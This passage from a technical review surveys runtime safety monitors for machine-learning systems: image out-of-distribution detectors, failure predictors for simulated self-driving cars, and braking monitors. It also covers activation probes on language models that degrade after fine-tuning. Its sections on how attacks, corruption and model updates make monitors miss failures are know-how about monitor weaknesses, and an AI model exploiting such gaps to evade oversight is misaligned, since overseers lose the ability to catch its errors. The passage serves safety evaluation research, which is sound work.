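The proof allows unlimited computing time for a search of images that nobody could complete in practice, so it does not provide a usable classifier or show that robust detection is impossible. It is most useful for checking claims. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 11 would imply a classifier far more robust than any known. It is more likely that those detectors had not been tested against a strong enough attack. The proof concerns altered images of known classes, so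 it doesn't directly cover an unfamiliar object disguised as a familiar one.

It also has little bearing on ordinary noise, because the second condition covers every image within ε. A monitor that catches 99.9% of the errors caused by random noise could be good enough for a camera, but it fails the condition if it accepts even one misclassified image within ε. Tramèr's search might find that image, so the monitor would not yield a robust classifier. A monitor can therefore work well against noise even if robust classification is not achievable.

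A rough calculation shows how much more an attacker can change a detector's score than random noise of the same size. Suppose that moving any one of an image's 3,072 values from darkest to brightest changes the score by 0.5, up for some values and down for others, and that the effects add up. An attacker who moves every value by one level in the most damaging direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.5/255 ≈ 6. If each value instead moves one level up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √3,072 × 0.5/255 ≈ 0.11, about 55 times smaller. Real networks are not this simple, and real sensor noise can be much larger than one level. Fog and blur also change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may not cancel.

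### Familiar objects in changed conditions

Mirzaei and Mathis also tested detectors without an attacker. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and changes of brightness, to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then measured whether detectors trained on CIFAR-10 could still tell the two datasets apart. Eight earlier detectors fell to average AUCs between 0.68 and 0.75. CSI, for example, fell from 0.92 on clean images to 0.68. With Gaussian noise, all eight scored between about 0.55 and 0.62, and with fog, six scored 0.60 or less. AROS did better, averaging 0.82.

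So ordinary corruption can make a detector nearly useless, though it doesn't reverse the scores as an attack does. The images are tiny and the two sets are hard to tell apart, so the figures are probably worse than for a less similar pair.

The test also misses a problem that matters in practice. Because the researchers corrupted both sets equally, a detector could get a high AUC even if fog pushed every score above the threshold. Finding this problem requires comparing foggy pictures of familiar objects with clear pictures of unfamiliar ones.

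In a standard test, a detector must separate ordinary pictures of known classes from pictures of new classes. The "full-spectrum" tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* add pictures of known classes under covariate shift, which the detector should also accept. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a blurry dog is still a dog. For ImageNet, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists three sources of these added pictures, which are ImageNet-v2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and similar corruptions) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions).

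Suppose a detector ranks an unfamiliar image above a clear familiar one 95% of the time, but above a foggy familiar one only 60% of the time. Its AUC is 0.95 in a standard test. If half of the familiar images in a full-spectrum test are foggy, the AUC falls to (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.775. This result depends on the share of foggy images the test's designers include, so it is not a prediction for any particular road.

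Zhang and colleagues concluded that full-spectrum detection is a significant challenge for all the approaches they tested. Training the classifier on artificially varied images helped in both kinds of test. In later full-spectrum tests on ImageNet, *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that a version of ASH, which modifies the network's activations before scoring, did best among the related methods it compared. But in the PRO experiments on standard CIFAR-10 tests, ASH did much worse than plain softmax, with an average AUC of 0.77 against 0.90, so a designer can't safely choose a detector by how it ranked on different images.

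Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should accept these images. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag covariate shift because it can make the network unreliable. Each position is reasonable for some images. A network may recognise a dog through light blur but not through heavy blur, so accepting all such images or flagging all of them would be wrong in one of those cases.

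### Judging a detector by the model's errors

Guérin and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only whether the model's answer is right. Their examples of the overexposed cat and the misclassified frog showed that a model can be right on an unfamiliar image and wrong on a familiar one.

This changes how a test labels images of known classes. Images of new classes keep their labels, because every answer the model can give for them is wrong. For known classes, the labels now depend on the model's output, and the ranking of detectors can reverse. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs of known objects and gets 90 of the 900 clear ones and 30 of the 100 foggy ones wrong.

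| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy photographs flagged | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Clear photographs flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Model errors caught | 30 of 120 | 80 of 120 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 70 of 880 | 40 of 880 |

Detector A identifies fog perfectly, but detector B is the better safety monitor because it catches more errors and rejects fewer correct outputs. A full-spectrum test would not measure how well they catch errors either, because it would count all 100 of A's alarms as mistakes, although 30 of them stopped a wrong answer. In experiments on popular image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that best detects errors.

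One drawback of their approach is that the labels apply to only one network, so researchers must relabel the inputs whenever the network changes, whereas they can reuse a set of unfamiliar images for any network trained on the same classes. Outside classification, someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Dario and colleagues describe the model scope as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate". For a runway detector, this means choosing how much the predicted rectangle must overlap the true one.

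A more serious objection is that a model can be right by luck. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right one time in ten. If a picture is so dark that the network is effectively guessing, a cautious engineer would want an alarm even when the guess is correct, but this scoring counts that alarm as a mistake. The effect should be small when a test includes many images and the model is usually right or usually wrong under each condition. It matters more under severe corruption, where a larger share of the correct answers may be lucky.

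Engineers can judge detectors by model errors and still use the scores described above. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can use many OOD detectors to look for model errors, provided they evaluate the detectors on that task. These detectors are also useful in practice because a well-trained network makes few errors on its training data, which leaves few examples for a monitor that learns only from past errors.

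## Failure predictors for self-driving cars in simulation

A car's camera records many pictures before the car leaves the road, whereas an image detector has to judge a single picture. The car's monitor needs to raise the alarm on only one of them, if it does so early enough. In a simulator, researchers can crash a car hundreds of times and check whether a monitor would have raised the alarm before each crash. These experiments have produced some of the best published results for runtime monitors.

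### Learning what a normal road looks like

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle, a monitor for neural networks that steer a car using images from a front camera. It uses an autoencoder that learns to rebuild images of normal driving. For each new image x, the autoencoder produces a copy x′, and the monitor calculates the average squared difference over the image's N pixel values:

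e = (1/N) × Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

The autoencoder and the steering network learn from the same kind of images, so a large error suggests that the steering network is also in unfamiliar conditions.

To set the threshold, the designers fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it. For one fitted curve in the paper, with an average error of about 0.038, a 5% rate gives a threshold of about 0.056 and a 1% rate gives about 0.065. The monitor compares the average of several recent errors with the threshold, so a single odd frame rarely triggers an alarm. The method needs no examples of bad weather or crashes.

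The researchers tested SelfOracle with three steering networks on three tracks in a simulator from the education company Udacity, at up to 30 mph. Nine of the 72 runs had normal sunny conditions. The others had rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or a combination of these, and the weather varied between mild and severe. A failure meant hitting something or leaving the road. The table gives the results for the version that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting. The researchers divided the drives into windows of about three seconds, and the false-alarm figures are shares of the windows that did not lead to a failure.

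| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results show that the 77% comes from the 5% setting. At that setting, the monitor would raise a false alarm roughly once a minute in good weather. The stricter setting reduces false alarms to about one every 25 minutes but misses almost half the failures.

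An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. At 30 mph the car covers about 54 metres in four seconds. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the Tesla example, a driver would stop in about 46 metres, so the warnings were early enough to be useful.

The paper also reports predictions up to six seconds ahead, because performance fell only slightly when alarms had to come earlier, but it advises caution about this result. The simulated weather worsened gradually, so signs of trouble were present long before each failure. There would be no such early signs when a car leaves a tunnel and meets low sun.

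### Checking the steering network's answers

SelfOracle uses only the camera image, so it may not detect a badly trained network on a sunny road. One alternative is to train several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and measure how much their steering angles differ. If five copies output angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, the standard deviation is about 0.5 degrees. If they output −6, 1, 4, 9 and 2 degrees, it is about 4.9 degrees, and the monitor raises an alarm.

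Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Bad weather caused some of them, and deliberately faulty steering networks caused the rest. They scored each monitor with F3:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

Here P is the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and R is the share of failures that the monitor predicts (recall). The score gives recall much more weight than precision. A monitor that predicts every failure but has only half of its alarms correct gets 0.91, while one that predicts half of the failures with no false alarms gets 0.53.

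Fifty networks together reached an average F3 of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for SelfOracle. They predicted all failures one second ahead and 84% of them three seconds ahead. Five networks still scored 0.90 and took only 2.5 milliseconds per image. The advantage over SelfOracle was largest for the faulty networks, where the five networks scored 0.93 and SelfOracle scored 0.57.

MarMot, which Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) introduced in *MARMOT*, needs only one network. It alters the camera image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the steering. If the monitor mirrors the image, for example, the network should steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. With s for the original steering angle and s′ for the angle from the mirrored image, the score is

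u = |s + s′|

A network that steers −10 degrees on the original image and +9 on its mirror image gets a score of 1. If fog changes the steering on the mirror image to +2, the score rises to 8. Other versions of this check darken or blur the image, change its contrast or add noise, none of which should change the steering much.

Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot in the Udacity simulator and on a small physical rover that follows coloured tape. On the rover, the mirror check raised an alarm before each of the 60 failures caused by faulty networks. When the researchers corrupted the camera image, it predicted only 35% of failures on one circuit and 65% on the other.

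### A rule for a detector that flickers

Engineers can also specify how a detector's output should behave over time and have the monitor check whether it does. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, which does this with signal temporal logic, the language Zhou and colleagues used for their insulin rules. In CARLA, another driving simulator, FAME checked whether a pedestrian detector registered any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

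In 31 of 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule without reporting a problem. FAME flagged 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 runs in good conditions. In one run, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, glare made a pedestrian disappear from the output for 12 frames.

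In both failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians, so it would presumably also miss someone the detector never registered.

Catching 29 of 31 failures mostly confirms that the software applies its rule correctly, because a "failure" was a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks. Three frames of low confidence may have no effect on how a car drives, and the experiment did not measure how many collisions the alarms could have prevented. Yang and Wang also adjusted the rule's limits using both normal and difficult cases. They do not report how many false alarms occurred in the other 69 difficult runs, where they would be most likely.

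The sample is also small. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 78.6% to 99.2% for its true detection rate. If the true rate were 78.6%, the monitor would catch 29 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.2%, it would catch 29 or fewer equally rarely. The data are therefore compatible with the monitor missing anywhere from fewer than one failure in a hundred to about one in five.

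For the 100 runs without a false alarm, Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate, or about one false alarm every 28 runs. Both intervals account only for chance variation among runs like these, not for differences between simulated and real fog.

### A monitor trained on degraded road signs

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor directly on bad conditions. The monitored model reads speed-limit signs and is right on 98% of clear images. They built the monitor in four steps:

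1. They took 4,110 images of signs and applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels (each including zero), which produced 25 versions of the image set.
2. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each version.
3. They labelled a version "normal operation" if accuracy was at least 70%, "reduced speed" if it was between 40% and 70%, and "stop" if it was lower. The numbers of versions were 15, 7 and 3.
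4. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.

The haze formula mixes each pixel value x with a fixed haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

With ε = 0.4 and a haze value of 200, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 110 and a brighter one of 150 becomes 170. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 60, which makes the sign harder to read.

The monitor assigned the right label to 92% of test images, compared with 60% for always assigning "normal operation". The labels usefully reflect how much the degradation reduces the sign reader's accuracy, not just how unusual an image looks. But all images with the same degradation get the same label, whether or not the sign reader reads them correctly. If the sign reader is right 65% of the time at some level of haze, the monitor is trained to signal reduced speed for every image at that level, including the 65% that the sign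 reader gets right.

The test images had the same levels of haze and blur as the training images. The researchers also shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so most of the signs in the test set had probably appeared in training under a different combination of haze and blur.

Vardal and colleagues did not test kinds of degradation absent from training. Evidence from other monitors suggests that the 92% would not hold reliably for them. The image-statistics monitor for runways caught defocus blur but missed medium frosted blur, and several image detectors trained against small pixel changes did badly on rotated images. A network trained on haze and blur may learn that weak contrast and soft edges mean danger. Sensor noise adds sharp detail, so the network could rate a noisy image as safe. A simple check would be to train the monitor on haze and blur and test it on noise.

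### How researchers count false alarms

Failure predictors look better when researchers count false alarms only in good conditions. Grewal and colleagues counted them on sunny runs, so an alarm in light rain that the car handled safely would not have counted against the monitor. These were apparently the same runs that they used to set the thresholds. For each method, they also reported the threshold setting that scored best on the test failures.

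Ayerdi and colleagues tested for this problem using milder disturbances that still let the rover complete its lap. On normal laps, the mirror check had raised false alarms at most 10% of the time. With mild image corruption, it raised them on 50% of laps on one circuit and 8% on the other. With slightly faulty networks, the figures were 53% and 23%. Some of these alarms could serve as early warnings, but a car that stopped each time would often stop unnecessarily.

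The unit of counting also matters. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitored Apollo, Baidu's complete driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and learns from recorded crashes to predict a collision within the next three seconds. They compared it with an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle that reads the same messages, and set both to a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame.

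The table counts a run as flagged if the monitor raised at least one alarm. The figures for safe runs follow from the paper's precision and recall.

| Scenario and monitor | Crashes flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, EvoEye | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, autoencoder | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Intersection, EvoEye | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Intersection, autoencoder | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |

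At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means an average of one false alarm per second. Most runs therefore contain an alarm, whether or not they end in a crash. When three alarms in a row were required, EvoEye still flagged 39 safe runs on the highway, down from 42.

EvoEye's median warning on the highway came 4.2 seconds before the crash, earlier than the three seconds it was trained to predict. Some of the early warnings were probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash. The alarms are still informative, since 22% of the highway frames it flagged came within three seconds of a crash, compared with 4% of all frames. But a car could hardly drive if it braked at every alarm.

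### The same monitors in other settings

None of these researchers tested a full-size car on a public road, so their results cannot be compared directly with crashes such as those in the Tesla inquiry. The rover tests do show whether success in the simulator carries over to a physical vehicle. The table gives the share of failures each monitor predicted in the experiments by Ayerdi and colleagues, with both figures where the rover's two circuits gave different results.

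| Monitor | Weather, simulator | Image corruption, rover | Faulty network, simulator | Faulty network, rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 100% | 9%, 10% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten networks | 26% | 31%, 37% | 22% | 53%, 33% |
| Mirror check | 54% | 35%, 65% | 43% | 100% |

SelfOracle predicted every weather failure in the simulator but only about a tenth of the image-corruption failures on the rover. Ayerdi and colleagues set thresholds differently from SelfOracle's original method, at 10% above the highest score on normal laps. But a different threshold would not have helped much, because SelfOracle's AUC for image corruption was 0.26 on one circuit and 0.52 on the other.

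Ayerdi and colleagues also report far lower results for disagreement between networks than Grewal and colleagues, even in the same simulator. For failures caused by faulty networks, one likely reason is that the two studies compared different kinds of networks. Grewal and colleagues seem to have used sound networks to score images recorded while a faulty one was driving. Ayerdi and colleagues compared networks that all had the same kind of fault, which may agree on a wrong steering angle. Their test is more realistic, since a carmaker that had sound networks would use them to drive.

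In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested SelfOracle with a much more capable driving model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of each plan. They retrained SelfOracle on about 126,000 images from simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. Nine of the 100 plans in the main test were unsafe. One version of SelfOracle flagged three of these and 16 of the 91 safe plans. Another flagged none of the unsafe plans and three of the safe ones. Of 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes, the first version flagged one and the second flagged two.

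Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate, and the exact 95% confidence interval for three out of nine is 7% to 70%. Still, these results are much worse than those from 2019, probably because the failures were different. The 2019 steering networks had trained only in sunshine, and the researchers made them fail by adding bad weather, so an unfamiliar image was a good sign of an approaching failure. A model with broader training can plan a dangerous turn on a clear day, when the image looks normal.

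Yu and colleagues had more success with a monitor that checks whether the planned path matches the model's explanation. If Alpamayo's explanation describes a lane change but its planned path turns into the kerb, the monitor should raise an alarm. A separate AI model compares the two, using a map to work out how the path relates to the lane. The best version flagged seven of the nine unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. It also flagged seven of the 15 harder cases.

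This check works only if the explanation is reliable. Yu and colleagues judged a third of 150 explanations unreliable, mostly because they included claims that the camera images did not support. The researchers excluded those cases from the test, but a car would need a way to recognise unreliable explanations while driving.

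## An emergency-braking monitor as the driving network learns

Each test of the failure predictors for self-driving cars used networks that did not change during the test. But manufacturers keep training their networks on data from cars on the road, so a monitor's test results may apply to a network that the car no longer uses.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a driving network in the CARLA simulator, left its emergency-braking monitor unchanged, and measured how many crashes the monitor prevented at five stages of the training. As the network improved, the monitor prevented a smaller share of the crashes the network would still have caused. In some comparisons, the car as a whole became less safe.

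### Replaying the same trips

A single "end-to-end" network drove the car, turning sensor input directly into driving commands. The monitor used no machine learning and had its own sensor, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It used two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object ahead, and raised an alarm if the car was too close to stop in time. Safety engineers usually recommend this kind of independent monitor.

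The researchers saved the network at five checkpoints, C1 to C5, with C1 the least trained. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips, which started from 150 places in a simulated town. A quarter of the trips had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town. The other trips had twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, or both.

Each network first drove every trip without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers recorded its commands and then replayed the trip exactly with the monitor running. Driving the trip again instead could have given a misleading result, because an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard.

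During the replay, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car covers about 28 metres in that time. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, which leaves roughly one second to detect the hazard and react.

Coverage in this study is a measure of crashes averted, not just hazards detected:

coverage = crashes averted by the monitor / crashes that would have happened without it

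If the monitor detects an obstacle but the car still hits it, the crash counts against coverage.

### Coverage and crashes at each checkpoint

Each cell of the table gives the crashes per kilometre without the monitor, then with it, and the coverage in brackets.

| Traffic | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.95 → 0.228 (76%) | 0.50 → 0.120 (76%) | 0.66 → 0.205 (69%) | 0.54 → 0.151 (72%) | 0.29 → 0.125 (57%) |
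| Pedestrians doubled | 0.95 → 0.257 (73%) | 0.48 → 0.130 (73%) | 0.68 → 0.204 (70%) | 0.64 → 0.218 (66%) | 0.32 → 0.147 (54%) |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.96 → 0.278 (71%) | 0.69 → 0.173 (75%) | 0.76 → 0.220 (71%) | 0.79 → 0.213 (73%) | 0.51 → 0.204 (60%) |
| Both doubled | 0.97 → 0.262 (73%) | 0.74 → 0.192 (74%) | 0.79 → 0.237 (70%) | 0.80 → 0.240 (70%) | 0.55 → 0.220 (60%) |

The monitor helped every network in every kind of traffic. Training also helped overall, since C5 with the monitor crashed less often than C1 with the monitor. But C5 had the lowest coverage in every row.

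C2 and C5 were the two best drivers. C5 crashed less often than C2 in all four kinds of traffic without the monitor, but more often in all four with it. The gap was largest in traffic with twice as many vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it.

C3 and C4, the two versions between C2 and C5, were worse drivers than C2, so a manufacturer that released only its best networks could replace C2 directly with C5. Between consecutive versions, the same reversal appears only once, from C3 to C4 with twice as many pedestrians. With twice as many vehicles, C4 was a slightly worse driver than C3, but the monitored car was slightly safer with C4.

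### How a better driver can reduce coverage

Suppose a monitor stops the car for every obstacle straight ahead but always reacts too late to people who step out from the side. The table compares two versions of a driving network over the same distance.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards straight ahead (all caught) | 90 | 8 |
| Hazards from the side (none caught) | 10 | 12 |
| All hazards | 100 | 20 |
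| Coverage | 90% | 40% |
| Crashes | 10 | 12 |

Version 2 of the network causes 80% fewer hazards than version 1, but the car crashes more often. Most of the hazards the network learned to avoid were ones the monitor would have caught anyway.

Coverage can also fall without any loss of safety. If version 2 caused 8 hazards ahead and 10 from the side, coverage would be 44%, but there would still be 10 crashes. For crashes to increase, the new version must either cause more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly or make existing kinds of hazard harder for the monitor to handle, for example by driving faster. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so their results do not show which of these happened with C5.

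Popov and Strigini (2010) had explained the underlying problem in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, a mathematical analysis of programs with error checkers. In one example, a program calculates sines and a checker rejects any result above 1. Suppose the correct answer is 0.84. The checker catches a faulty program that outputs 1.2 but misses one that outputs 0.5. If the two programs fail equally often and always in these ways, they are equally reliable, but the checker catches all of the first program's errors (100% coverage) and none of the second's (zero coverage). Coverage therefore depends on both the checker and the program it checks, so engineers cannot calculate the reliability of the combination from the separate reliability of each part.

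### What this means for safety arguments

Engineers would like to assess the network and the monitor separately and combine the results:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

This would save a lot of testing. Suppose the target is at most one accident in 100 million kilometres. To show this directly with 95% confidence, a car would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without an accident. If the hazard rate is at most one in 100,000 kilometres and coverage is at least 99.9%, the formula gives the same accident rate. Showing each of these two bounds with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 kilometres without a hazard and about 3,000 simulated hazards that the monitor handles successfully.

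The calculation is valid only if the simulated hazards resemble those the current network causes. Suppose an update halves the hazard rate but reduces the monitor's coverage from 99.9% to 99.5%. An engineer who still assumes 99.9% would calculate one accident in 200 million kilometres, while the true rate would be one in 40 million.

Terrosi and colleagues calculated this error for their own car. They used the coverage measured with C2 to predict the accident rate with C5, and got 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

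The problem could be harder to notice with a very good monitor. A fall in coverage from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the share of hazards that end in a crash, which cancels the benefit of halving the hazard rate. In a test with 3,000 hazards, the expected number of misses would rise only from three to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Companies have argued for redundant designs on the grounds that each part can be tested separately. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a car with two complete driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. The company expected to validate each system, and later updates to it, with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. The same objection applies here, even though the backup is a second full driving system rather than a simple braking monitor. An update could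 reduce the camera system's failures overall but increase the number that occur in situations where the radar and lidar system also fails.

Some current reliability models have the related limitation that they assume constant failure rates. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption when comparing four fault-tolerant designs, though its models allow for failures that affect several components at once. The assumption is reasonable for comparing designs, but to apply such a model to a real car, engineers would have to estimate the rates again after each software update.

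Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to test the network and the monitor together whenever the network changes. They acknowledge that this is much more work than testing the parts separately.

### How firm the result is

The driving networks drove very badly. Even C5 crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. The researchers stopped training early so that there would be many crashes to count, and they present the study as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. A mature network may already avoid most of the easy hazards, in which case further training might change coverage less.

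The study also followed only one training run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The fall in coverage between C2 and C5, from about 75% to 58% on average, is probably too large to be due to chance if each figure is based on a hundred or more crashes. The increase in the car's accident rate, which ranged from 4% to 18%, is less certain, because two counts of about 100 accidents would often differ by 15% through chance alone. C5 did worse in all four kinds of traffic, which makes chance less likely, but all four comparisons used the same two networks and starting points.

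Earlier workshop slides with the same title give another reason for caution, because they show almost no decline in coverage. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported 75%, 82%, 75%, 77% and 74% for C1 to C5. That analysis appears to have used a quarter as many trips as the later paper. The later paper does not explain why its coverage for C5 is so much lower.

The slides instead emphasised the fall in the share of alarms that were correct, from 63% with C1 to 10% with C5. Part of this fall is unavoidable when a driver improves, because there are fewer crashes to predict while false alarms continue.

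Neither analysis includes the harm that false alarms could cause. The replay method prevented the monitor from braking until a crash was two seconds away, so the monitor could avert crashes but never cause one. In the 2022 results, the monitor raised a false alarm on 0.4% to 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is one false-alarm frame every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Some of these frames would belong to the same episode, and some alarms were correct but early, since any alarm more than two seconds before the crash counted as false. Even so, a real car that braked hard at every alarm would be at serious risk of being hit from behind. A better driver could make this worse by learning bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that trigger the monitor.

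### A robot that fails less often but less visibly

A later experiment with a simulated robot arm showed the same fall in coverage but no loss of safety. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to place a cube in a tray. The monitor, a vision-language model (an AI model that can answer questions about images), judged from a picture whether the robot had succeeded. They selected training examples using the simulator's record of what had happened, so the robot was not learning to fool the monitor.

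One common failure was a "hover", in which the robot kept holding the cube above the tray floor. The gap under the cube was easy to see from the low front camera when the cube was above the tray's rim, but hard to see when the cube was below it. The table gives the number of hovers in 10,000 attempts and, in brackets, how many of them the monitor wrongly accepted as successes.

| Position of the cube | Before training | During training |
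|---|---|---|
| At or above the rim | 1,093 (66) | 84 (4) |
| Below the rim | 499 (431) | 91 (82) |
| All hovers | 1,592 (497) | 175 (86) |

The robot's success rate rose from 67% to 97%, while the share of hovers the monitor caught fell from 69% to 51%. The share fell mainly because more of the remaining hovers were below the rim, where the monitor misses more of them. Its miss rate at each position changed little. The number of missed hovers still fell from 497 to 86, because the robot also hovered below the rim far less often. In the example of the two driving networks, crashes increased because the failures that the monitor tends to miss became more common.

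Training success does not explain the whole fall in coverage. When Guan and colleagues refitted the robot's controller to all its attempts, good and bad, its success rate stayed at 67%, but the monitor's coverage of hovers still fell to about 59%. The main result comes from one monitor, one task and one camera position, with a simple scripted controller. It supports the claim that coverage depends on the model being monitored, but is not evidence that improving the model will usually make the whole system less safe.

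### Monitors that read a model's internal values

The lidar monitor's readings do not depend on the driving network's activations. A monitor that reads those activations is more vulnerable to updates, because retraining can change what they represent.

Duan (2026) measured this effect in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* using probes. These are small classifiers that read a language model's activations to detect properties such as harmful requests or private information. Suppose a probe reads only one activation, and private information raises it by 4. After retraining, the same information might raise that activation by 1 and a different activation by 4. The model still represents the information, but the probe now receives a quarter of the signal it received before.

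Duan trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the unchanged probes again. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, reduced the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only about 2%. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for private information, but in only 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

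The damage was usually repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, calculated how to convert the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the converted values. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in a targeted test, which counted a case as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. The method would not restore coverage in the lidar study, because the meaning of that monitor's input had not changed.

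Higher accuracy does not reliably make a model easier to monitor. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of the same image classifier, each trained differently. Average detection improved as accuracy rose to the level of a standard version, then declined among the more accurate ones. The decline was slight and varied between detectors, so the study gives more reason to doubt that higher accuracy helps monitoring than to expect that it hurts.

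Another option is to let the monitor keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. The monitor uses the activations of the network that controls the arm to predict whether a run will fail. When the robot switched to a new task and a network retrained for it, the unchanged monitor's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.54, close to chance. Updating only the monitor's last layer after each run, based on whether the run had succeeded, gave an AUC of 0.66 after the switch.

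An AUC of 0.66 is still low for a safety monitor, and the method must observe failures to learn from them. That is acceptable when the failure is a robot dropping a cube, but a car manufacturer could not wait for crashes on the road and would have to get examples from simulation or near misses.

Physical changes can make even a simple braking rule out of date. At the same speed and braking force, a car with 20% more mass needs 20% more distance to brake, so a monitor set for the lighter car would act too late. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the safety rule to the engineering models of the vehicle, so that a recorded change in mass or braking force automatically updates the rule. This works for changes that engineers can describe, but further training gives them no comparable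 description of how a network's mistakes have changed, so they have to find out by testing.

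## Monitors with a mathematical guarantee

The lidar braking monitor's coverage was measured, so it applies only to the network versions tested. Other researchers try to prove guarantees about a monitor. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Its value depends on which mistakes it rules out and on whether the assumptions hold once the system is in use.

### Widening the ranges of a box monitor

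Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested box monitors on a laboratory race track and found that they could raise too many false alarms, for example on 1% of images. Slight changes in daylight could push a neuron's value just outside the range recorded in training. Enlarging the ranges with a second set of images did not solve the problem.

The remedy was to calculate how far a small change in the input could move each neuron's value, and to widen the ranges by that amount in advance. For example, a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1 and −2 has the value x₁ − 2x₂. The training data contain the pairs (3, 1) and (3.4, 1), and each number may be off by up to 0.1. For each pair, the neuron's value is lowest when x₁ is 0.1 too low and x₂ is 0.1 too high.

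| Training input | Value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.0 | 2.9 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.7 | 3.1 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.3 |
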